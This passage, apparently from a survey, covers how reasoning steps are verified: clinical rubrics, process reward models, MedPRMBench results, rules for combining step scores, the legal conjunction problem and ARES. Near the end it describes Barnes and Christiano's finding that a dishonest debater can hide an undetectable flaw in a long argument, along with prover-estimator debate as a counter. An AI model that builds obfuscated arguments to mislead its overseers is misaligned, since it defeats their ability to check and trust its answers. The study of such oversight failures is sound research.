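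Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, turned these criteria into a scoring guide. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT write short arguments for possible answers to questions about school science or facts in Wikipedia. Annotators scored about 1,000 of the arguments from 1 to 5 for relevance, redundancy and sufficiency, and judged whether the science premises were true. More than 30 conditions linked the sufficiency score to the others.

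One argument was that erosion best explains the width of the Grand Canyon, because the canyon has become wider, erosion can change a landscape, and the canyon is a landscape. It scored 2 for sufficiency. No premise connected erosion with widening, and the last one added almost nothing.

The resulting dataset, RDTE, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement between annotators and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Two earlier datasets, whose annotators had answered a broad question about whether the reasoning went wrong, had alphas of 0.34 and 0.31. The detailed scales probably helped, but the datasets also contained different arguments, and RDTE's annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had practised together. An alpha of 0.53 is still below 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff suggested for tentative conclusions.

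RDTE also shows why acceptability matters. No argument for a wrong science answer passed, but some arguments for wrong answers about Wikipedia facts passed because nobody had judged whether their premises were true.

The pass mark of 4 was still close to entailment, since it allowed only a redundant premise or a small gap that would not trouble an ordinary reader. One argument was that the Chinese city of Ordos is in the west of the country because it is rural and rural areas are often in the west. The annotators called this a fallacy and gave it a 2, though as a statistical inference it gives the conclusion some weak support. A physician's step from three findings to a kidney infection would probably fail too, so a medical checker would need a different pass mark.

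GPT-4 scored 59 on the science arguments when given the same instructions as the annotators, up from 44 with an earlier prompt. The score gives extra weight to avoiding false acceptances. Weir and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on GPT-4's verdicts, and it scored 66. The smaller model was stricter than GPT-4. It accepted fewer of the good arguments (57%, compared with 90%), but a larger share of the arguments it accepted were good (68%, compared with 55%).

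### A rubric for clinical inferences

R-IDEA grades a whole written justification, and the script concordance test grades a single change of belief. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, set out a standard for the inferences in between. They call it "validity", but they do not require entailment, because clinical reasoning is often probabilistic or abductive. An inference has to be clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point. Slightly shortened, the scale is:

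| Score | What the rater finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | A fundamental error or contradiction that destroys the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment |
| 2 | Several unsupported inferences or contradictions, with important conclusions that the evidence does not justify |
| 3 | Mostly defensible reasoning, with one or two doubtful inferences that leave the main conclusion unchanged |
| 4 | Evidence for every clinically important inference, and no serious contradiction |
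| 5 | Consistently good support, explicit links to the evidence and, where the task calls for it, reasons for preferring one interpretation without overstating the case |

Suppose a model writes, before the scan, that the woman's findings make a kidney infection most likely but that a stone or appendicitis is possible. This answer would probably score 4 or 5, and raters could not lower the score after seeing the scan, because the rubric rules out hindsight. If the model instead wrote "she has a kidney infection, so she needs no scan", the answer could score 1, because acting on that conclusion might harm her.

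The rubric also distinguishes inferences from invented facts. "She probably has a kidney infection" goes beyond the patient's record but is acceptable if it is defensible and suitably qualified. An ungrounded claim about her medical history is unacceptable, even if it sounds plausible.

Jiang and colleagues state that nobody has yet tested whether raters using the rubric agree, whether it measures what it should, or whether it is useful in practice. Scores depend heavily on how each rater understands "clinically defensible". They cite a related teaching tool on which even trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement. Raters also score the response as a whole, so a score of 3 does not show which inference is doubtful. Training a checker to find bad steps requires a label for each step.

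### How a verifier learns

A process reward model is a language model that has learned to score each step of a trace. Developers can use its scores to train another model or to choose among several answers. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, trained one for medicine (they are a different group from the one behind ProcessBench). The procedure was:

1. Collect reasoning traces and divide them into steps.
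2. Label each step "+" if it is good and "−" if it is bad.
3. Show a language model the question and the trace, and have it predict the label at the end of each step.
4. Adjust the model to make the right labels more probable.

The training minimises a penalty, which for step k is:

penalty = −ln P(right label for step k, given the question and steps 1 to k)

When the right label is "−", the penalty is 0.36 if the model gives "−" a probability of 0.7 and 2.30 if it gives only 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore change the model most. After training, the probability of "+" is the step's score, and the verifier flags any step that scores below 0.5.

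What the verifier learns depends on the meaning of the labels. A label of correctness records whether the step is right, usually in an expert's opinion. A label of usefulness records the step's utility, measured by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. The two can conflict, as they would for the woman who turned out to have appendicitis:

| Step, written before the scan | Correct? | Useful for reaching "appendicitis"? |
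|---|---|---|
| "A kidney infection is the most likely cause so far." | Yes | Seldom |
| "Her pain began around her navel." (invented, but typical of appendicitis) | No | Often |

Zheng and colleagues cite the paper on Med-PRM, an earlier medical verifier, for the same concern that usefulness labels undervalue early steps that are sound but do not lead to the right answer. A verifier trained on such labels learns to judge steps with hindsight, which the clinical rubric forbids. For Med-PRM, a language model instead judged each step using retrieved medical documents.

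### MedPRMBench

Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark from seven collections of medical questions, keeping those that GPT-4o-mini got wrong at least half the time. Experts wrote the correct reasoning for 57% of the test questions, and language models wrote the rest. Models then inserted 14 types of error into the reasoning. One altered trace cites a result from a blood test for AFP, a tumour marker, although the case contains none. Later steps rely on the invented result, but the trace still reaches the correct diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma.

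Then 86 physicians reviewed the labels on nearly 15,000 candidate questions. A physician's correction stood only if at least two of three language models supported it. The researchers dropped 1,600 questions that failed this vote. This probably made the remaining labels more consistent, but it may also have removed many of the cases on which a careful physician and a model disagree.

The test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one altered trace, and 113,910 step labels in all. A separate set of 6,870 questions is for training. The main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising good ones. An F1 score is high only if a checker finds most of the steps in question and seldom mistakes others for them. These results are for the altered traces:

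| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Good steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM's verifier | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| Meditron3-8B, prompted | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of 20 prompted models. It caught slightly more wrong steps than the trained verifier but raised many more false alarms. In a trace with six good steps, it would wrongly flag about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.3 for the trained verifier. QwQ-32B caught the most wrong steps in the table because it rejected nearly every step.

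The comparison favours the trained verifier, which learned from thousands of errors made in the same way as those in the test. GPT-5.4 was only prompted, and stronger models have come out since. GPT-5.4's score may also depend on how it is asked to judge the steps. When the researchers asked it for a numerical score for each step on a subset of 800 questions, its PRMScore was about 80, though that subset may have been easier.

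The trained verifier's success varied greatly with the type of error:

| Error in the step | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong number or calculation | 97.5% |
| Dismissing reasonable alternatives | 96.8% |
| Being misled by irrelevant information | 95.5% |
| Redundant step | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | 91.5% |
| Invented finding | 86.4% |
| Overconfident claim that contradicts the case | 86.3% |
| Too few possible diagnoses | 84.9% |
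| Ignoring the patient's circumstances, such as age | 81.0% |
| Wrong order of events or causes | 73.6% |
| Contradicting an earlier step | 71.3% |
| Missed safety check | 68.8% |
| Claim that conflicts with medical evidence | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

A missing prerequisite is something the reasoner had to establish first but did not, such as kidney function before a scan with contrast dye. The verifier missed nearly half of these errors. They are hard to notice because the researchers made them by deleting a step, while most of the easily caught errors were made by inserting or changing text. Missed safety checks, which also involve deletions, were among the hardest to catch too. Lists of diagnoses that were too narrow are a partial exception, since the verifier caught 84.9% of them.

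Including examples of missed safety checks in the training set, without changing its size, raised the share of these omissions caught by 20.2 percentage points. Including examples of missing prerequisites raised the share caught by only 7.4 points. In both cases, false alarms on correct traces also rose by at least one point.

### Why training on mathematics is not enough

Most process reward models are trained on mathematics. Zheng and colleagues tested six of them on the clinical traces and reported results for the three that first reproduced their published performance on mathematics. These three accepted at least 94% of the good steps but caught only 31.7%, 5.5% and 4.7% of the wrong ones.

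One likely reason is that the verifiers lack medical knowledge. "She has an infection, so give her amoxicillin" contains no arithmetic error, and a verifier can detect the danger to a patient with a penicillin allergy only if it has learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Clinical errors also include missed safety checks and incomplete lists of diagnoses, which have no counterpart in the mathematical benchmark that Zheng and colleagues adapted. A physician must also combine a patient's history, examination and test results, while a mathematical problem usually includes everything needed to solve it.

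The benchmark does not measure how much each of these differences contributes. Some of the failure may also come from the 0.5 cut-off, since a verifier could score wrong clinical steps lower than good ones and still accept both.

Training on medicine helped more with mathematics than the reverse. The model behind the medical verifier scored 10.8 on ProcessBench, a mathematics test, before training and 55.3 afterwards, though the best mathematical verifier in the comparison scored 73.1. The medical training seems to have taught the model something general about checking steps, but that does not happen with every model. A verifier based on Llama did slightly better than this one on the medical test, with 87.2, but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench.

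### When experts disagree about a step

A verifier trained on expert labels also learns from the experts' mistakes and disagreements. To measure agreement, Zheng and colleagues had two physicians independently label each of 1,000 altered traces. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps. Given how often each label occurred, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 50.5%. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, was therefore:

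(84.7 − 50.5) ÷ (100 − 50.5) = 0.69

This is fairly good agreement, but it may overstate how often physicians would agree unaided, because both saw the same labels proposed by the system and could simply accept them. All 1,000 traces also came from cases with expert-written reasoning, so the figure doesn't cover model-written reasoning.

Agreement also depends on what physicians are judging. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had three physicians decide whether a model's answers about real laboratory reports met 1,296 criteria. They compared each physician's judgments with a reference based on the other two, and a fourth physician settled ties. Agreement was highest for clinical calculations. It was lowest, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.69, for whether the answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient,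 which is the kind of step that a test of support is meant to judge.

An automated grader agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on these criteria with a kappa of 0.70. Zhao and colleagues warn against concluding that the grader is better than a physician, because the criteria were ambiguous.

A verifier's scores could reflect such disagreement if its training preserved it. If two of three physicians accept a step and all three labels are used in training, the penalty is smallest when the verifier gives "+" a probability of 67%. MedPRMBench has one final label for each step, so a verifier can learn about disagreement only indirectly, from similar steps with different labels. The released data also include the physicians' initial judgements, which other researchers could use.

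### A test of judging evidence

In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) report that language models are poor at judging whether evidence supports a claim. They gave six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten cases in which a clinician had made a doubtful diagnosis. The models had to decide whether each case entailed a second statement, contradicted it or did neither. The models averaged 24% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

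In one case, the patient has the same three findings as the woman with the fever, plus a urine culture containing E. coli. Her physician attributes her symptoms to a pulled muscle. The statement to be judged is that she has a urinary tract infection, and the official answer is "entailment". In one response, a model called the statement reasonable on the evidence but labelled it a contradiction because the physician disagreed. This is a real mistake, and a checker that made it would approve bad steps whenever a confident expert had taken them.

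The 24% is harder to interpret. The findings strongly support an infection but do not entail one, so a model that took the labels literally should answer "neither" and would be marked wrong. Another of the study's tasks does use the strict standard, and its official answer is that pneumonia is not "ruled out" because it is still possible, though unlikely. A model that consistently applied either the strict standard or the looser one would get some of these answers wrong.

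The same models did much better on direct questions. When asked whether the pulled-muscle diagnosis was incorrect because the culture and symptoms confirmed an infection, nearly all of them answered yes. Across such questions about doubtful diagnoses, they averaged about 93%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge but lack the internal structure to apply it. The difference may also come from how the questions were posed. A direct question names the relevant evidence, while the three-way choice requires the model to find it and then choose a label designed for deduction. With only ten cases and models from 2025 or earlier, the study cannot show which explanation is right.

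### Support, or the look of expert prose?

A verifier can score well without judging whether steps are supported if wrong steps are worded differently from good ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simple program that uses only how often each word appears in a single step, without the case or the rest of the trace. They matched good and wrong steps for length and position. Given one good step and one wrong step, the program correctly identified the wrong one about 75% of the time. The wording of single steps therefore contains much of the information needed to pass the test.

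The researchers also replaced every patient's case with an unrelated one and kept the traces unchanged. A step that relies on flank pain has no support in a case about a broken wrist, so a verifier that compared steps with the case should have rejected many steps it had accepted. The trained verifier gave the same verdict as before on 96.7% of the steps.

This result makes the verifier's success with invented findings puzzling. Only the case shows whether a finding is invented, yet the verifier caught 86.4% of them even though changing the case hardly affected its output. It may recognise them by how models write when they make something up. A more favourable explanation is that it could be comparing each step with earlier ones, since traces usually repeat the patient's main findings. It would then be checking coherence, and would miss a trace that misreported the case from the start but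 stayed consistent with that error.

There is also evidence that the verifier learned more than style. It separated wrong steps from good ones far better than the word-counting program did, though the two were tested on different samples. It also improved in mathematics, which familiarity with medical prose would not explain. When the researchers trained it without the physicians' review, the share of wrong steps it caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of correct traces with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

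Another argument for the verifier is less convincing. It caught 81.3% of the wrong steps in traces written by experts and 69.1% in those written by models, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that it does not just recognise altered machine text. But a verifier that relied on style would also do better on the experts' traces, because the inserted errors are usually the only sentences in them that a model wrote.

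Mistakes that models make on their own are a fairer test of the verifier than inserted ones. Three models answered each medical exam question 64 times, and the verifier chose the best trace. In five of six comparisons, this did worse than taking the most common answer. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores helped by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. The scores contain some information about real reasoning, but much less than the verifier's result of 86.6 on inserted errors suggests.

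Rewarding good steps during training gave more encouraging results. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a step assesses the evidence it has found and applies it to the patient. A language model judged each step by these criteria, and the scores became part of the reward for a second model learning to answer medical questions. A small Qwen3 model averaged 56.5% accuracy on seven tests when only right answers earned a reward and 61.2% when good steps did too. An even smaller model improved from 41.0% to 47.8%.

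Rewarding expert-sounding prose alone would probably not have raised accuracy like this. But the criteria also encouraged the models to search for evidence, so the models may have improved by looking up more rather than by reasoning better from what they found. Their scores on the criteria also rose, but that is weak evidence of better reasoning because the training rewarded those scores directly.

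How Zhang and colleagues chose their criteria could also weaken a safety check. They removed any criterion that more than 95% of the sample traces met, because it did little to separate good traces from bad. But a criterion that 96% of traces meet could catch a dangerous omission in the other 4%.

Rubrics can reward length too. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for short, normal and detailed answers, and found that each extra 1,000 characters went with a 0.058 rise in rubric score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this increase is deserved, because a longer answer can include more correct points. But a model can also gain marks by writing more without judging the evidence any better.

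A more precise test of whether a verifier judges how well the evidence supports a step would keep the reasoning trace the same and change one decisive finding in the case. If the woman's urine culture were negative instead of positive, physicians could say in advance which steps should lose support, and a verifier that still gave those steps the same scores would not be using the evidence.

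## Combining step verdicts into a verdict on the whole

A step-level check gives a verdict on each step, but a physician or judge usually needs one verdict on the conclusion. In a deductive argument, if the premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is true, however many steps there are.

When steps are only plausible, each one adds a chance of error. Suppose a trace has ten steps, each relying on the one before, and each has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader who judged the steps one at a time would accept them all, even though at least one is probably wrong. The conclusion may still be true, as it was when a model gave the wrong reason for the effect of a violin mute, but the argument supports it much less than any single step suggests.

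*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents that carry out tasks in steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. Checking and correcting each step helps only if:

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

Here *p* is the chance that a step is right. The checker flags a share *c* of wrong steps, and the agent repairs a share *r* of those it flags. The checker also flags a share *f* of right steps, and the agent spoils a share *b* of those by "correcting" them.

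Suppose *p* is 0.95, the checker catches 80% of wrong steps and the agent repairs half of those. If the checker also flags 10% of good steps and the agent spoils 30% of those flagged, the left side (wrong steps repaired) is 0.02 and the right side (good steps spoiled) is 0.0285. The check then lowers success on the ten-step task from 60% to 55%. If the checker flagged only 2% of good steps, the check would raise success to 70%.

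### The conjunction problem

Legal scholars call the same arithmetic the conjunction problem. Laurence Tribe seems to have raised it first, in 1971, but the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen started the long debate about it in 1977. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness injured her, and she proves each claim to a probability of 0.7. Each claim is above the civil threshold of 0.5. But if the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below the threshold.

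Cohen concluded that ordinary probability does not fit legal proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to defend it, including Philip Dawid's proposal to measure support by likelihood ratios, because several independent testimonies together support a case more than any one alone. But Rafal Urbaniak showed that the likelihood ratio for two claims both being true can still be lower than the ratio for either claim alone.

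Edward Cheng would compare the plaintiff's case with each specific alternative:

| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| Careless, and caused the injury | 0.49 |
| Careless, but did not cause the injury | 0.21 |
| Caused the injury, but not careless | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.09 |

The plaintiff wins under Cheng's rule because her account is the most probable of the four. Urbaniak objects that the defendant needs only one of the plaintiff's claims to be false, which has a probability of 0.51. The best explanation on the list may therefore still be more likely false than true.

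Kevin Clermont would take the lowest value instead of multiplying, so a case whose claims are proved to 0.6 and 0.7 is proved to 0.6. He takes the rule from fuzzy logic, which measures how well a description fits something, such as how round a sloppily drawn circle is. In *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, Schwartz and Sober (2017) reply that his main example works only because he treats a 70% showing of fault as if fault were certain.

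They also criticise the proposal, associated with Allen and Pardo, that the jury should compare whole stories. Under this proposal, if the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.36 and the defendant's has 0.35, the plaintiff wins, even though nearly 30% of the probability belongs to explanations that neither side presented.

Schwartz and Sober's own answer is simpler and more convincing. The paradox arises only if proving each element is *sufficient* to win. If it is only necessary, the plaintiff at 0.49 loses without contradiction. They find that most American jury instructions treat it as only necessary, although the forms some juries use to record a finding on each element are less clear. A checker that accepts a trace because every step scored above some threshold treats passing each step as sufficient, which is the assumption Schwartz and Sober reject.

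They also think scholars have exaggerated how much having to prove several elements lowers the probability of a plaintiff's whole case, because the elements are seldom independent. Four independent elements would each need a probability of about 0.84 for the whole to reach 0.5. But suppose there is a 95% probability that the defendant was careless *if* he caused the injury. The plaintiff then needs to prove causation only to just over 52.6%. Ten independent facts at 0.8 have a joint probability of under 11%, but the facts in a good case make one another more probable. A shaky eyewitness's account may have a probability of only 0.5 on its own, but close to 1 once other strong evidence points to the same person. Anyone who multiplies the scores in a trace should therefore score each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are right.

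### Evidence that converges

Steps that do not rely on one another can add up to a strong case even if each is weak, like the weak studies that a court weighs together. Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A physician makes four findings, each three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. One finding raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, which is still a weak case. If the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among those without it, all four together multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81. The odds become 81 to 9, a probability of 90%.

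A mistake also does less damage when findings converge than when steps form a chain. A chain fails if any link is wrong, but if one of the four findings turns out to be a laboratory error, the other three still give odds of 27 to 9, or 75%. So a checker has to know whether steps form a chain or converge before it combines their scores. Many traces contain both structures. A physician may infer a kidney infection from several converging findings, then choose a drug by a chain: bacteria caused the infection, this antibiotic kills those bacteria, and the patient can safely take it. One way to recover the structure is to have the model list what each step rests on, as Canoğlu and Qara's system does.

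Related findings are not independent evidence. Fever and chills, for example, usually have the same cause, so a trace that counts them as separate findings overstates the evidence. Under the clinical rubric of Jiang and colleagues, raters therefore check that a model does not double-count related findings when it revises a diagnosis.

*BayesPath* (2026), a method for AI agents that examine images of tissue slides, prevents this with a cautious cap. Together, the views of a slide that the agent reads can't shift the odds further than the most informative one would alone. Under such a cap, the four findings would leave the odds at 3 to 9. The cap is sensible if only one view contains the relevant evidence, as the method assumes, but it is far too strict for separate findings.

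Agreement among several traces from the same model is weak evidence for a similar reason. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a method that merges many traces into one graph and counts how many contain each step. An error that several models share gains weight just as a correct step does, so the method keeps competing conclusions for the reader to inspect.

### Rules for combining scores

Developers who use process reward models mostly apply one fixed rule to every trace. Four common rules give very different results for these two traces of ten steps:

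| Rule | Nine steps at 0.95, one at 0.3 | Ten steps at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Weakest step | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean (tenth root of the product) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the step scores gives the chance that a whole chain is right, provided each score is the chance that a step is right if the earlier ones are. The chain can't be right more often than its least reliable step, and it is right that often only if every other step is right whenever that one is. If ten steps are each right 90% of the time, all ten could be right anywhere between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 35%.

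The average estimates the share of steps that are right, not whether the conclusion follows. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean to choose among answers to questions about images. The geometric mean still penalises a very weak step but does not penalise a trace merely for being long.

*MAPLE* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applies the weakest-step rule to medicine. A model writes several traces for each question, a medical verifier scores every step, and each trace gets the score of its worst step. For each answer, the system adds up weights based on the scores of the traces that reach it. It treats the answer with the highest total as correct and trains the model towards it. Fan and colleagues chose the rule because a single wrong step may invalidate a medical conclusion. A step that overlooks a penicillin allergy can do so, but a false side remark, or one misread finding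 among four that support the same conclusion, is less likely to. *ReasoningFlow* found that most wrong steps had no connection to the final answer.

MAPLE got 73.0% on MedQA (medical exam questions) and 83% on DDXPlus (diagnostic cases) by choosing the trace with the best score. The Med-PRM verifier, choosing among traces from a model without the extra training, got 71.4% and 79%. These results do not show that the weakest-step rule is best, because the comparisons vary the training and the verifier but not the rule. Many of the scores are whole percentages, which suggests test sets of about 100 questions, so a four-point lead may be a difference of only four questions.

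Direct comparisons have found little difference between the rules. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, not the group behind *ReasoningFlow*) compared the product of the step scores, the lowest score, the average and the last score, and found that the lowest performed very slightly better than the others. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a slight advantage for the average in mathematics but uses the lowest score, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof.

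The differences are probably small because these experiments only involve picking the best of several traces, and a trace that scores badly under one rule usually scores badly under the others. The choice of rule matters more when a checker has to accept or reject a single trace. With a threshold of 0.5, the product rule would reject the ten steps at 0.8, and the other three rules would accept them.

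The right rule for combining scores also depends on what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one when the verifier was trained on labels of correctness. If the labels record how useful a step is, each score already predicts whether the final answer will be correct, so multiplying the scores counts the same doubt repeatedly. For these verifiers, the last step's score worked better, since it takes the whole trace into account.

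*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) reports that for a verifier of this kind, adding the steps' log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), worked much better than multiplying their probabilities or taking the lowest one. Adding log odds is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the rule treats the steps as converging evidence. The rule may rank traces well, but its result is not a reliable probability, since ten steps at 0.8 each would give odds of more than a million to one.

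A checker can also avoid the problem by judging the whole trace at once. Lee and colleagues tested verifiers on questions from 14 subjects and on medical and legal exams. The most reliable verifier wrote an assessment of the entire trace and gave one verdict. A similar model that checked each step did worse, which they attribute partly to accumulating errors. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of good steps and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 40% of sound ten-step traces. Many step checkers also stop at the first mistake, so they give no credit to a trace that later corrects it.

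Their experiment does not show that step checks are worse in general. Another language model wrote the step labels, and Lee and colleagues think mistakes in those labels were part of the problem. In mathematics, a verifier trained on step labels written by people did better than one trained only on final answers. A single verdict also does not show a physician which step to question.

### ARES: judging a step on what came before

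The fixed rules ignore which steps depend on which. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ARES that accounts for these dependencies. ARES uses a language model to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a set of statements supports a new one. The paper calls this "probabilistic entailment", but its example shows support rather than entailment. If a woman puts on running shoes and stretches at sunset, the claim that she is going for an evening run might score 0.85.

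ARES works through the trace many times:

1. It keeps each given premise with the probability that the premise is sound.
2. It scores the first step using only the premises it has kept.
3. It keeps that step with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise discards it.
4. It scores the next step using only the statements it has kept so far, and continues to the end.
5. It repeats the whole process and averages the scores for each step.

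Suppose a premise has a 0.9 chance of being sound. A step has support of 0.8 if ARES keeps the premise and 0.2 if it does not. The step's score is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the next step depends on this one in the same way, its score is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. In a long chain of such steps, the scores approach 0.5, while the product approaches zero. The product gives the chance that every step is right. The ARES score also includes the support a step would have if earlier steps were wrong, so it is closer to the chance that the step itself is right.

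ARES can also handle converging evidence. In the earlier example, four findings made a disease 90% probable and any three made it 75% probable. If there is an even chance that one finding is a laboratory error, and the language model correctly estimates how strongly the findings support the diagnosis, ARES gives the diagnosis a score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.83. The weakest-step rule would give it no more than 0.5.

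With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider, so ARES samples them. For a trace of *m* steps, it needs at most this many samples to get every score within ε of its exact value with probability 1 − δ:

N = ln(2m ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Checking ten steps to within an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence takes 265 samples in theory. In practice, ARES needed 3% to 31% of the theoretical number because many samples repeated the same question. The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the language model misjudges how well the findings support a diagnosis, more samples will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that misjudgment.

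With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, ARES averaged 72.1% macro-F1 on four benchmarks. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for finding sound steps and unsound ones. ClaimTrees, a set of long artificial chains, raised the average substantially. ARES scored 90.3% on it, nearly 28 points above the next best method. On the other three sets ARES averaged 66.0%. It scored 0.3 points below the best rival on one set, and 0.9 and 4.4 points above the best rival on the other two.

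ClaimTrees suits the method because You and colleagues built it to include errors that spread to later steps. In one example, a trace derives the symbol SG from a rule that does not exist, then correctly applies a real rule to SG. The last step is valid, but its premise is unsupported. A checker that treated all the earlier steps as true gave that step a perfect score, while ARES gave it zero because it had already discarded SG. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89% or above while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

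Ordinary traces contain fewer errors of this kind, or at least fewer that annotators have marked, which is why the simpler methods came so close. A further test was to choose the sound trace from a pair. When step scores were averaged, the simpler method that judges each step on all the earlier ones chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 73% for ARES. When only the last step's score counted, ARES chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 24% for the simpler method.

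### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

ARES needs a model that can identify a bad step when it reaches one. In *Debate update* (2020), the AI safety researchers Barnes and Christiano described arguments for which this fails. They were testing debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer directly. Two systems defend opposing answers, and a human judge decides between them. The debaters split the argument into parts and keep narrowing the dispute until the judge only has to decide one small claim.

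Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has about a 1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the error 10% of the time.

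Rejecting every argument of this kind would mean rejecting honest arguments that look the same. An honest debater may also need 100 difficult steps, and an opponent can always claim that one of them must be wrong. If a checker scores every step at 0.99, both arguments get 0.99 under the weakest-step rule and 0.37 under the product rule. No rule that uses only those scores can distinguish them.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. A quick test proves that factors exist, so one of those two claims must be false, but showing which one would require progress on finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in a real debate, since the honest debater could explain that the test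 is easy to verify and factoring is hard. But they could construct less obvious arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying.

To argue for a dishonest answer, a debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and is about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or robust enough to hold despite several errors.

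### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose different rules that do not require anyone to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how probable it thinks each answer is.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
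4. The prover picks one subclaim to split further, and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. When the claims are small enough, a human judges the last one.

After the opening answer, the prover gains points only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and larger errors earn more. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, so the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error is at most about 0.01. An obfuscated argument therefore earns almost nothing. Similarly, a physician who can see that a patient is getting worse can reject a 100-step argument for discharge without finding the faulty step.

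Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without vastly more computation. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small.

For an honest prover to win, the argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some fixed number ρ. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made its main theorem wrong.

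One example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance of changing the conclusion, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. If no two subclaims are ever wrong together, a 1% chance of error in each creates a 10% chance that the argument fails.

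An honest prover's guaranteed average gain shrinks as ρ grows. For an argument that splits through *d* levels, the gain is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1). With five levels, that is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, which is hard for a model making a difficult diagnosis. If these conditions fail, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but it may also defeat some true ones.

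## Matching the test to the kind of step

ARES scores every step by how strongly the earlier statements support it. But a trace about a patient contains several kinds of step, which go wrong in different ways. Checking the patient's record will reveal a misquoted temperature but not a badly chosen diagnosis. Another design is to classify each step, then apply the test for its kind.

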